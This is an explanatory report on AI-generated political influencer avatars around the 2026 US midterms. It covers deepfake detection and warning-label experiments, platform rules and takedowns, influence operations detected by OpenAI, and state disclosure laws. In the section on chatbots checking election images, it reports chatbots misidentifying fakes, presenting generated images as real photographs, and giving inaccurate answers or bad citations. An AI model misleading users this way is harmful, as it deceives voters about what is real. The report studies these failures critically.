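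A realistic appearance doesn't always help synthetic influencers. *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers*, another review, found that humanlike characters drew more engagement than animated ones in some tourism advertising, but that real people did better in other studies. In an experiment described in MediaCat UK's *Influencer study*, researchers randomly assigned participants to a cartoon-like character, a realistic virtual character or a real person. The cartoon-like character did as well as the real person, and both did better than the realistic virtual character.

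That result may not count against the political avatars, although they are realistic imitations. Viewers may dislike a realistic character because they notice something wrong with it. If they take Dana for a real nurse, they may respond to her as they would to a real influencer. Her operator's success would then depend on how many viewers notice that she isn't real.

### Telling a real person from a generated one

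Few viewers in a Utah Valley University study noticed when a speaker was AI-made. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, published by Amacher, Banner and colleagues in June 2026, surveyed a politically representative sample of 632 Americans. Participants first said how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure about federal housing assistance, then watched one of four videos in which a real or AI-made speaker argued for or against it. The researchers measured participants' reactions before telling them the video might be a deepfake and asking them to judge whether it was.

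Of the people who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% recognised it, 58.7% thought it was real and a quarter were unsure. TechBuzz News (2026) reported this as an 84% chance that a viewer would believe a deepfake, which wrongly counts unsure viewers as believers.

KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reports that participants recognised genuine material only half the time, though that was about three times as often as they recognised deepfakes. The higher rate doesn't mean that they could tell the two apart, because "real" was also the most common answer about the deepfakes. Across both kinds of video, 19.3% of the answers were "deepfake". If about half the participants saw each kind, roughly 22% of those watching a real person called the video fake, a higher share than among those watching a deepfake.

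These results are more relevant to AI influencers than most research on political deepfakes, because participants didn't know the speakers. They couldn't compare a speaker with a familiar politician, just as Dana's viewers can't compare her with a real Dana. The team filmed two researchers reading the same script and used AI to replace one's face and voice with the other's. TechBuzz News reported that this took a weekend on an old student laptop. However, each fake still used a real person's movements, while software generates everything in Dana's video, and a fully generated speaker might be easier or harder to spot.

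The 16.4% figure comes only from this second study. The university's first, from autumn 2024, found that people detected deepfakes about as well as a coin flip would. Hope Fager, who led the research for the second study, took the lower rate as a sign that technology was outpacing the public. Some of the drop may instead come from the questionnaire, because the 2026 survey let people answer "unsure", and those who did had no chance of guessing correctly.

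The research group Epoch AI has better evidence of a change over time. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Jackson Schiff told Utah Public Radio that fakes had been easy to spot even a few years ago. She was right that the task had become harder, but a rate of 71% suggests that it was never very easy.

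Familiarity with deepfakes made little difference to accuracy in the Utah study. People who said they were not at all familiar with them judged 41.9% of videos correctly, while those who said they were extremely familiar judged 40.5% correctly. Kaye Banner, one of the researchers, told KSL that people who think they are too smart to be deceived are the perfect target.

The published percentages don't quite support that remark. Among people who felt very or extremely confident about a deepfake, 58% were wrong and 16% were right, almost the same as among everyone who saw a deepfake. These figures show that confidence didn't help, but not that it did harm. Amacher and colleagues state that the "extremely confident" participants were wrong most often, but give no separate percentage for that group in the text.

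*What happens when AI detectors fail?* (Pal, 2026) describes research suggesting that structured training can greatly improve people's ability to recognise AI-generated faces. The Utah result doesn't contradict this, because the survey asked how familiar people felt and did not train anyone. But a trained person who has been asked to examine a face has an advantage over someone scrolling through TikTok, who has no particular reason to check whether Dana is real.

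### No common mark for synthetic content

A voter who can't tell by eye whether election material is real might ask a chatbot. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots on this task. Its researchers used AI tools to make false election material, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about ineligible voters, then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

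Some chatbots also made the fakes more believable. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the chatbots linked generated images to events that may or may not have happened, and presented the images as photographs taken by real people. A voter who had only been suspicious of a picture could leave the conversation convinced that it was real.

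The researchers repeated the test after a California law began requiring AI companies to put identifying data in the images their tools generate. Google's Gemini was the only chatbot that read this data, and it became more accurate and more cautious, explaining what the data showed and telling the user to look for other sources. The rest still did badly. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, Ahmed (2026) attributes this to most chatbots not looking for the data.

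Norden's explanation supports Jackson Schiff's warning about standards. The law lets each company mark its images in a way that other companies' tools can't read, so Gemini may recognise a picture made with Google's software but miss one made with OpenAI's. A missing mark proves very little, since Dana's operator could also use a generator that adds no mark, or record the video from a screen, which would normally produce a copy without the original file's data.

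The Brennan Center's fakes showed supposed events and documents, so the error rate for talking avatars could differ. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) also tested chatbots, asking several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the same claims. The errors after publication are more worrying for voters, because by then a chatbot could have found the correct answer.

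Chatbots are much more likely to help voters check what an avatar says than whether the person shown exists. All six chatbots that the Brennan Center tested rejected false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, even when the researchers posed as believers and pressed them. Half of the answers still contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A voter could reasonably ask a chatbot whether a governor is about to resign, then open the sources it cites.

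### What a label can undo

Disclosure labels may not be enough if fakes can "feel true," as Daniel Schiff said. Most state laws on AI in political advertising rely on disclosure, but Schiff said research suggests that disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading voters, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

His colleague Christina Walker, who helped create the lab's database, designed an experiment on this. Participants look at a random selection of authentic and artificial social media posts, and software records what they click to find out more. They also answer a survey and receive a sheet telling them which posts were authentic. Elon News Network reported that when Walker described the work at Elon University in October 2024, the team was waiting until after the presidential election to run the full experiment. The results don't appear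 to be public. The design would be useful for studying avatars because it records both what people believe and whether they try to check a post.

In a related study, *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), University of Bristol psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments in which people watched a video of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing. Some participants first received a warning that the video was a deepfake. Those who believed the warning should have ignored the confession, since a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt.

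The second experiment, with 275 Americans, measured the effect of a warning most clearly. A fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe, and participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say.

| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| A real video with noise covering the confession | −0.29 |
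| The deepfake with no warning | 2.14 |
| The deepfake after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| The deepfake after a warning that this video was fake | 0.62 |

The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points when participants had no warning. With the specific warning, the rating was still 0.91 points above the level for people who couldn't hear the confession, so the warning removed a little under two-thirds of the effect. Schiff's statement to Reuters is therefore too pessimistic if it means that labels do nothing. But the groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so the exact fraction of the effect removed is uncertain.

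The third experiment used a video that is closer to the avatars. Clark and Lewandowsky used AI to generate footage of "Amelia Palmer", a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to her followers that someone saw her eating meat. They trained the software on three minutes of footage of an actor telling an unrelated story. The researchers asked the 223 British participants whether Palmer had been seen eating a burger. Those who had read a warning that the video was fake still gave an average of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for those who watched the real actor without a warning.

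Some participants had believed the warning and still relied on the confession, which fits Schiff's point about fakes that feel true. But participants may simply have treated the confession as a clue the researchers wanted them to use, much as a reader accepts what a character says in a novel. They knew they were in a study, and the people in the story were fictional, whereas someone who sees Dana on Instagram has no such reason to accept her story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this simpler explanation.

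The speaker in the official's case was confessing, but an avatar is more likely to accuse somebody else. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested an accusation with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness name a fictional politician as the driver. The video made people more likely to think the politician was guilty. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

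The researchers also varied the witness's accent. People trusted her slightly more when she sounded Indian than when she sounded British, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that people may notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is familiar. If so, the blonde avatar that Trump reposted could have become easier to recognize as fake when its heavy foreign accent changed to an American one within a day. The result might differ, however, for American viewers and a different accent.

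### Labels on opinions

Most of what Dana offers is opinion, unlike confessions and accusations, which are claims about facts. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested labels on AI-written arguments about public policy. Some readers saw a label crediting AI, others saw one crediting a human, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved readers' support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

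Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their support moved almost as much as that of people who thought a human had written the text. It moved 1.04 points less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Even the largest reduction in that range would be less than a third of the average effect.

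That result makes sense for an argument, because a good reason to support a policy is just as good if software wrote it. Dana gives no reasons, however. Her appeal depends on being a nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, and viewers learn from the label that no such nurse exists. A label might therefore weaken her appeal more than it weakens a written argument. But viewers still see her looks and friendliness after they have read the label.

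Labels could also give viewers more useful information than the word "AI". *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduces its persuasive effect. A similar label on an avatar would say that someone had invented her to win votes or sell flags, but a platform could add it only if it knew the operator's motive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a study of 1,992 people, found that a general warning also reduced the effect of an AI model's persuasion, by 1.81 points on a scale combining people's attitudes with a decision about donating money.

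### Can positive content draw people to a cause?

Jackson Schiff was right that voters should expect flattering fakes. They made up more than half of the lab's 2024 sample, and most of them were obvious fantasies. Their effect is harder to establish because researchers have paid more attention to deepfakes that attack politicians. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. The researchers questioned participants more than once, over three waves.

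An attack and a friendly endorsement may work differently, so those experiments can't show that Dana would make people like Republicans. Advertising research gives the idea some support. In a study described in Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers*, people who felt a social bond with an AI influencer were more willing to buy what it promoted, even though they knew it wasn't real. But this is an association, and people who already liked the product might have felt closer to the character. The study also measured only people's immediate response to an endorsement.

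The Utah Valley survey's main conclusion is that deepfakes influenced potential voters as effectively as real videos. To measure influence, Amacher and colleagues subtracted each person's first answer about the ballot measure from their second and ignored whether the result was positive or negative. A person who moved towards the speaker's position therefore counted the same as one who moved away from it.

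Suppose ten people watch a video supporting the measure. Five become one point more favourable and five become one point less favourable. The study would report an average change of one point, even though average support stayed the same. Some people also give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and the study would count that as influence too. A group that watched no video would have shown how much answers change anyway, but the study didn't include one.

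The study found no significant difference in how participants reacted to real and synthetic speakers. Participants also rated both kinds about equally for trustworthiness, knowledge and persuasiveness. That is good evidence that an AI-made stranger can pass as a credible speaker, but it doesn't establish how much either kind persuades. The measure was also fictional, so participants had no long-held opinion of it to defend, whereas most American adults already have a view of Trump.

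### Where the claim about shifting voters comes from

The Times article on the avatars went further by stating that AI "can meaningfully shift voter opinion". The version in The Star cites no study. The most likely source is a widely covered experiment that David Rand and colleagues published in Nature. In August and September 2024, they asked 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Trump, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

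The chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. This was about four times the effect that earlier studies had measured for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The researchers found larger effects in Canada and Poland.

The experiment's participants were talking with a chatbot, which can ask a Trump voter what matters most to them, answer an objection and try another argument if the first one fails. Dana's video is the same for everyone, lasts a few seconds and contains no argument, and a bored viewer can scroll past it. The experiment also gave participants a chatbot that opposed their candidate, while a recommendation feed will tend to show Dana to people who already like what she says.

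The advertisements are a better comparison. If the chatbot's 3.9-point effect was four times that of a political video ad, the ad moved people by about one point. An avatar's video is usually cheaper and less informative than a campaign ad, so one point seems a generous guess for a single viewing. Many viewings could add up, and an expert quoted by the Times described the use of so many avatars as "spray mode" rather than precision. But the tenth video may add much less than the first, particularly if the avatars all use the same script.

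AI can persuade people without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which reading AI-written messages changed people's attitudes on subjects including a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. Reading a message is closer to watching a video than a conversation is, because the reader can't reply. But the messages were written arguments for a policy, and nobody has shown that a video of a smiling woman saying "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" has a similar effect.

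### False consensus and votes

Of the possible effects, the illusion of consensus that Andrew Yoon described is the most specific to invented supporters and has the least evidence. Neither the Utah survey nor the Bristol experiments included a question about how many other people shared the speaker's view, and no experiment appears to have tested whether AI influencers create this illusion.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could build an imitation feed of 50 posts and randomly assign people to see no Republican nurses, one or ten. Afterwards everyone would estimate what share of American nurses vote Republican. If the group that saw ten gave higher estimates, the researchers could repeat the test with labels on all ten videos. The Bristol results suggest that the labels might not cancel the effect completely, although they should, because invented nurses are no evidence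 about real ones.

Evidence about votes is even harder to get. The Nature study measured attitudes and voting intentions, as Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* explains, and people can change their survey answers without changing how they vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can also affect behaviour, but this finding doesn't show that an avatar's video changes anyone's vote.

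Researchers can use public American voting records to check whether a person voted, though not for whom. They could therefore test whether avatars persuade supporters to turn out, which may be a more realistic goal than converting opponents. But if about half of the people in a study normally vote, detecting a rise of half a percentage point in turnout would take roughly 157,000 people in each of two groups, and the test would still miss a real effect of that size one time in five.

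There are also reasons to expect any effect on votes to be small. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that people had exaggerated the influence of generative AI. According to the review, large numbers of voters are hard to persuade, and their circumstances, culture and personal history matter more than AI-generated content. The right audience is also hard to reach. This seems less of a problem for avatars whose posts have had 500,000 views, but many of those viewers may already support Trump, and some may live outside the United States.

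### How useful was the lab's advice?

The lab's soundest advice is Jackson Schiff's suggestion to ask what a post promotes. A viewer can see that Dana's posts promote voting Republican without knowing whether she exists. The question is also useful if Dana is real, since real influencers have biases and may have sponsors.

Checking the source is harder. Dana doesn't name her hospital, and an online search for a nurse called Dana in Ohio would prove nothing. Viewers could look at her account instead, where a recent start date, constant posting or captions that also appear on other accounts would be reasons for doubt. That takes far more effort than watching the video. In *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, Russell (2026) treats misinformation as a systemic problem and describes research on the limits and drawbacks of expecting individuals to be constantly sceptical.

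One of those drawbacks appeared in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, where a general warning that deepfakes exist made participants less willing to trust genuine evidence. Those who saw the real video of the official's confession after the warning rated his guilt at 1.49, compared with 2.18 for those who saw it without a warning. A politician caught on camera would benefit from that distrust, as the lab's directors know from their own work on false claims of fakery.

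Looking for other evidence works when an avatar makes a factual claim. A viewer can check whether Governor Newsom is resigning, but not whether Dana's support for Republicans is sincere. Viewers who follow the advice to do this after a strong emotional reaction could also overlook her, because a friendly post may not provoke one. Norden gave similar advice and told voters to be particularly sceptical of scandalous material close to election day, which would not cover Dana either.

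Brandon Amacher, who directs the Utah Valley lab, told TechBuzz News that campaigns teaching people to spot telltale signs ask them to do something almost nobody can do, so he wanted platforms and lawmakers to do more of the work through watermarks, identity checks and faster removals. Jackson Schiff's suggestions relied less on spotting flaws in a picture, and voters could use them before any platform or legislature acted.

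An opinion poll is a better way to check whether everyone agrees with Dana, because even a real nurse from Ohio can speak for only one voter.

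## May to November 2026: labelling rules, removals and later AI personas

A label from her operator or the platform would have made it easier for viewers to tell that Dana, the imaginary nurse, was AI-generated. TikTok, Meta and YouTube required such labels in 2026, whatever the operator's motive. Whether state laws applied mostly depended on who had paid for a post or whose face it showed.

### The platforms' rules

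Under the guidelines that TikTok submitted to California's attorney general in April, creators must label AI-generated content that shows realistic people or scenes. They can use TikTok's label or add a clear caption, watermark or sticker. Meta had a similar rule for photorealistic content. YouTube's rule covers realistic synthetic people, voices, places and events, according to Sadek and Turner's study for Graphika.

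On TikTok, leaving out the label is a fairly minor offence. Moderators may remove the post, restrict it or just add a label themselves, depending on the harm the post could do. An operator can lose the whole account for breaking other rules in the same guidelines.

| TikTok's rule in spring 2026 | Does it cover Dana's account? | Would an AI label solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Label realistic AI-generated people | Yes | Yes |
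| Don't pretend to be a fake person "with the goal of misleading people" | Yes, if the operator wants viewers to think she is real | Probably, if viewers notice it |
| Don't use automation to run many accounts or post repetitively | Only if the operator automates the work | No |
| Don't post paid political advertising | Only if someone paid for the political message | No |

The advertising ban applies even when the creator discloses the payment. A campaign that hired Dana's operator to promote its candidate on TikTok would break the rules even if it clearly labelled her.

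TikTok also bans AI-generated content that misleads people about matters of public importance, and one of its examples is a political endorsement that never happened. Taken literally, that example covers any post in which Dana backs Trump, because the nurse does not exist. But the examples just before it concern public figures, so TikTok probably had faked politicians and celebrities in mind. It has applied the general rule to invented people, though. In April it told PolitiFact's Tuquero that it had removed the accounts with crying soldiers under that rule. It treated the 304 accounts on The New York Times's list as spam.

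TikTok announced in August that new guidelines would replace these rules on 24 September, before the election, according to *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the company's policies.

### What the companies did

The Decoder reported that TikTok planned to remove the pro-Trump accounts. Nobody has published a final count, so it isn't known how many of the 304 were still online in November.

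In July, TikTok announced that it would test better ways to detect accounts devoted to AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026) notes that the tests looked at whole accounts. This should help detect avatars, because 40 videos with the same script and a changing face look suspicious even if a single video of Dana beside her truck seems harmless. But TikTok didn't explain which accounts would qualify or what would happen to them.

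TikTok also reported that it had removed over 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or nearly a million a day, and had tagged more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated. Researchers can learn little about the avatars from either figure. To judge how well the labelling rule worked, they would need to know how many AI-generated videos went untagged, and TikTok can't count the ones it doesn't detect.

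Meta explained its disclosure rule to the Times, but it doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the accounts that GRAIL found on Instagram and Facebook. Its known removals were of other accounts, including Jessica Foster's and the pages with crying soldiers, and came after journalists asked questions. In June, Hill (2026) reported in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* that both platforms were taking steps to remove AI influencers who appeared to use Black women's content without consent. Real women had a reason to complain about those influencers, which is not true of a wholly invented supporter who copies nobody in particular.

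YouTube had told the Times it was checking the nine channels that Alethea's analyst found, but there is no public report of the result. YouTube removed far more channels from a collection that Graphika published in July.

### Graphika's 300 accounts and channels

Sadek and Turner found over 300 accounts and channels posing as experts on economic, social and political subjects. More than 150 of them, identified in May and June, used a recurring set of AI personas to comment on world affairs, the economy or the price of gold and silver. These accounts and channels were on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and other platforms. The rest included more than 140 YouTube channels with deepfakes of real commentators, such as the television host Rachel Maddow and the retired army colonel Douglas Macgregor.

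The total happens to be close to the Times's 304, but the two collections have little else in common.

| | GRAIL | The New York Times | Sadek and Turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Number | About a dozen accounts | At least 304 accounts | Over 300 accounts and channels |
| Platforms | TikTok, Instagram, Facebook | TikTok | YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and others |
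| What qualified | Not published | AI-generated posts promoting Trump's movement | Recurring AI personas, or deepfakes of public figures, posing as experts |
| Political slant | Mostly pro-Trump | Pro-Trump, because of the search rule | Much of it neutral, with recurring anti-West and pro-China commentary |
| Operators | Unknown | Unknown; spammers, according to TikTok | Unknown; some may be seeking profit |

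The Times would not have counted most of Graphika's personas, since a synthetic analyst who criticises American policy in the South China Sea is not promoting Trump. Dana, who claims no expertise, would not have clearly fit Graphika's collection. The later study therefore shows that operators were using AI personas for other kinds of politics, but since hostility to the West is not support for the Democratic Party, it doesn't show whether the spring searches had missed a Democratic network.

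The reason for the anti-West slant is also unclear. A government might have ordered it, or the operators might have noticed that such videos did well. Sadek and Turner describe much of the discussion as factual and unbiased, which would be a roundabout way to spread propaganda, though propagandists do mix true material with false. Some channels deleted their old videos and started again with a different persona or subject. An operator seeking views has good reason to do that, and also to make the gold and silver videos, which may attract viewers with money to invest. Profit seems the more likely motive for those channels.

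One persona appeared on 154 channels, often enough for social media users to recognise it and turn it into a meme. Reusing a face saves work, but seeing it on several channels gives viewers a clue that it is artificial. The operators of the pro-Trump avatars ran the same risk by using the blonde in braids and other characters on several accounts.

Most of the YouTube videos in the study had labels, while Sadek and Turner saw none on this content on other platforms. Since the operators were posting similar material on every platform, YouTube's rules or enforcement probably explain the difference. The labelled videos still drew an audience, and some viewers left comments and questions for the personas, which is broadly consistent with the experiments on warnings.

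By the time the study came out, over 200 of the YouTube channels were gone, about two-thirds of the collection. The publicly visible reasons included violations of YouTube's community guidelines and of its or Google's terms of service. Most of the videos had labels, so missing disclosures are unlikely to explain most of the removals. Spam and impersonation are more likely grounds, but the notices don't show who ran the channels.

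### What an AI company can see

Graphika's analysts had to work from what the channels published, but a company that supplies the AI model can also read its customers' requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China, that the company banned for apparently working on covert influence operations.

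The first group produced comments and cartoons for X, blaming data centres for ordinary Americans' rising electricity bills. Some posts linked to genuine news stories about the power grid. An outside researcher might have found the accounts suspicious, but many Americans really are angry about their bills, and such a comment doesn't show where its author lives.

OpenAI had better evidence. The users wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese but asked for replies in English, and they used VPNs to hide their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. They also uploaded work reports for ChatGPT to polish. One report recommended creating trustworthy, everyday personas on Facebook, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice they were connected. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese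 technology company with provincial governments as clients.

No one could have reached that conclusion from the content alone, because the spam pages that 404 Media found on Facebook also attacked data centres. The Chinese contractor was presumably working for money too, so TikTok's conclusion about the 304 accounts does not rule out a political client, even if TikTok is right that the operators wanted to be paid.

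The second group OpenAI described made cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the users belonged to.

OpenAI also examined some related accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had no requests to read and had to rely on the same signs as outside researchers. The accounts dated from late 2025, had few or no followers, reposted the second group's material and had quoted the same unrelated post within hours of that group. OpenAI judged that they were likely part of the same network, a weaker finding than the one about the contractor.

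OpenAI is an interested party, since the campaigns attacked the company and the data centres it depends on. Outsiders also can't inspect the requests. But the report doesn't exaggerate the campaigns' success. Most of the posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations, which means it stayed on one platform and didn't spread beyond its own accounts. By contrast, some posts by the pro-Trump avatars, which showed no sign of government backing, had half a million views.

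The suppliers of the software for those avatars may hold similar records. These could suggest a commercial motive if an operator asked for captions that would sell more caps, or a political one if the operator entered instructions from a campaign. The maker of Emily Hart used Google's Gemini, so Google may have had his requests. No AI company has published such evidence about the accounts that GRAIL or the Times found, and a supplier would have no records of requests to a model that an operator ran on a home computer.

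### Does Utah's law reach an invented nurse?

Utah Public Radio described Utah as one of over 20 states that require an AI disclaimer on any media intended to influence voting, and one of two that also require a notice in the file's metadata, the information stored along with a picture or video. The law is narrower than that. Utah Code's *Disclosure of synthetic media* (2024) applies only when a post meets three conditions:

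1. A campaign committee, a political action committee, a political issues committee, a party or "a person using a contribution" paid for it.
2. Its purpose is to influence voting for or against a candidate or ballot proposition in a Utah election.
3. It contains synthetic media, meaning material that generative AI substantially produced.

Dana clearly meets the third condition. The second is doubtful because she talks about voting Republican in general and doesn't name a candidate in Utah. The law would be even harder to apply to posts that only praised Trump, since he wasn't on the ballot in 2026.

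Suppose Dana is presented as living in Salt Lake City and tells viewers to vote for a particular candidate for Congress. If her operator invented her to sell flags and no political money was involved, the video still wouldn't meet the first condition. The operator could omit the disclaimer without breaking this law, however many Utah voters saw the video.

If the candidate's campaign paid for the video, however, the words "This content generated by AI" would have to stay on screen whenever Dana appeared. The file would also need an embedded record, designed to reveal tampering, of who created the video, who edited it and how they used AI. If a wealthy supporter hired the operator directly, the answer is less clear and would depend on whether the money counted as a contribution.

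Enforcement would be difficult even then. The law allows a person to sue the creator or sponsor, with a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. If a court counted every video separately, the 37 videos from the avatar that changed six times could bring a penalty of $37,000, hundreds of times what they probably cost to generate. That might deter an identifiable campaign, but nobody can sue an operator they can't identify. A viewer who sees no disclaimer also can't tell whether the law required one.

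A second Utah law, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), applies regardless of payment. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for the midterms. It requires the makers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed data showing that a picture, video or recording is synthetic. Social media platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect such data when it follows a common standard, let people in Utah inspect it and not knowingly remove it. These duties apply whether Dana's operator has political or commercial aims.

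The data will be hidden in the file, so viewers will have to look for it. Platforms also don't have to show anything that could reasonably identify a particular user, so a suspicious viewer in Utah could learn that software made Dana, but not who had used it. Operators could still avoid disclosure by using a small AI system that the law doesn't cover, or by filming the video from a screen.

### How many states have such laws

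Southern Maryland Chronicle reported in May that 29 states had laws regulating deepfakes in political messaging. The figure came from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, and is the closest thing to an official count. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* gives 28 as of 9 January. A state may have passed a law between the two dates, or the two organisations may classify a borderline law differently. The radio report's "over 20" is consistent with both figures because it covers only states that require disclaimers.

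Most of the laws counted in the total of 29 require disclosure, and few ban deepfakes outright. WashU Law's *Political Media* gives Minnesota as an exception. Minnesota's law prohibits unauthorised deepfakes of candidates circulated to injure the candidate or influence an election, even if they are labelled. Many of the states' laws apply only during a set period before an election, so they could miss a video posted in April.

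Courts have blocked political deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because they probably violate the constitutional right to free speech, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. State laws typically exempt platforms, news organisations and obvious satire.

Neither of the two common kinds of law covers an unpaid invented supporter. Minnesota's ban protects candidates from fakes of themselves, and Dana is not a candidate. California's disclosure law is aimed at political committees, and Utah's is also aimed at political spenders. A broader law elsewhere might cover her, so she is not necessarily legal in all 50 states. But far fewer than 29 states had a rule written with someone like her in mind, and no federal law covered her case.

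### Why paid advertisements are easier to count

Campaigns' own AI-made advertising, most of it from the Republican side, is much better documented than the anonymous avatars. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 164 AI-generated ads by early September and more than 200 a month later. By then the group put spending on them at over $100 million, roughly 1% of the more than $10 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact estimated for all campaign advertising. Broadcasters keep records of who bought political airtime, campaigns report their spending, and ads normally name their sponsors. These records give researchers a list of ads, and they only have to judge which ones contain AI-generated material, though they can still get this wrong. No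 such list exists for anonymous avatars, because their operators pay no one to distribute the videos. Spending would also be a poor measure of their reach, since a post that cost $3 can get 500,000 views without paid promotion. The counts of campaign ads don't show whether the ads worked, and Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, found that their effect on turnout was unclear.

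### By the election and after

GRAIL doesn't appear to have updated its count after May or said what became of the accounts in it. The Times's list has had no public follow-up either. Some replacements appeared, such as the X account that reused Jessica Foster's pictures and the Facebook page of AI-generated troops that started in July, but two examples aren't enough to tell whether invented supporters became more or less common before the vote.

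Much of the deceptive content that researchers and reporters described in the autumn showed real people. AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities attacking Democrats began appearing on X in early September. Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of such posts, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). In April, the Times had suspected something similar of the pro-Trump avatars.

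Steel found that the Canadian trade-war network, which put AI voices on stolen footage of real influencers, started in August, during tense trade talks and a run of votes that included Quebec's election. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) reports a Michigan case in which bot accounts based in India posted street interviews with real voters for a fee. The case shows that accounts run from abroad for money can be carrying paid political material. This is relevant to the spring avatars, though it doesn't show that anyone paid their operators.

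No published study has measured whether the avatars changed any votes. Researchers and policy experts met at Georgetown University a few days before the election to discuss AI's role in it. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about AI's reliability and effectiveness.

Tech Times UK's *MAGA Influencers Face Uncertain Future After Trump's Republicans Suffer Midterm Election Rout* (2026) describes a heavy defeat for the party that most of the known avatars supported. The national result can't show whether the avatars helped, because Republicans might have lost by slightly more without them or by the same amount. Many of the operators may not have minded who won, as long as people kept watching.
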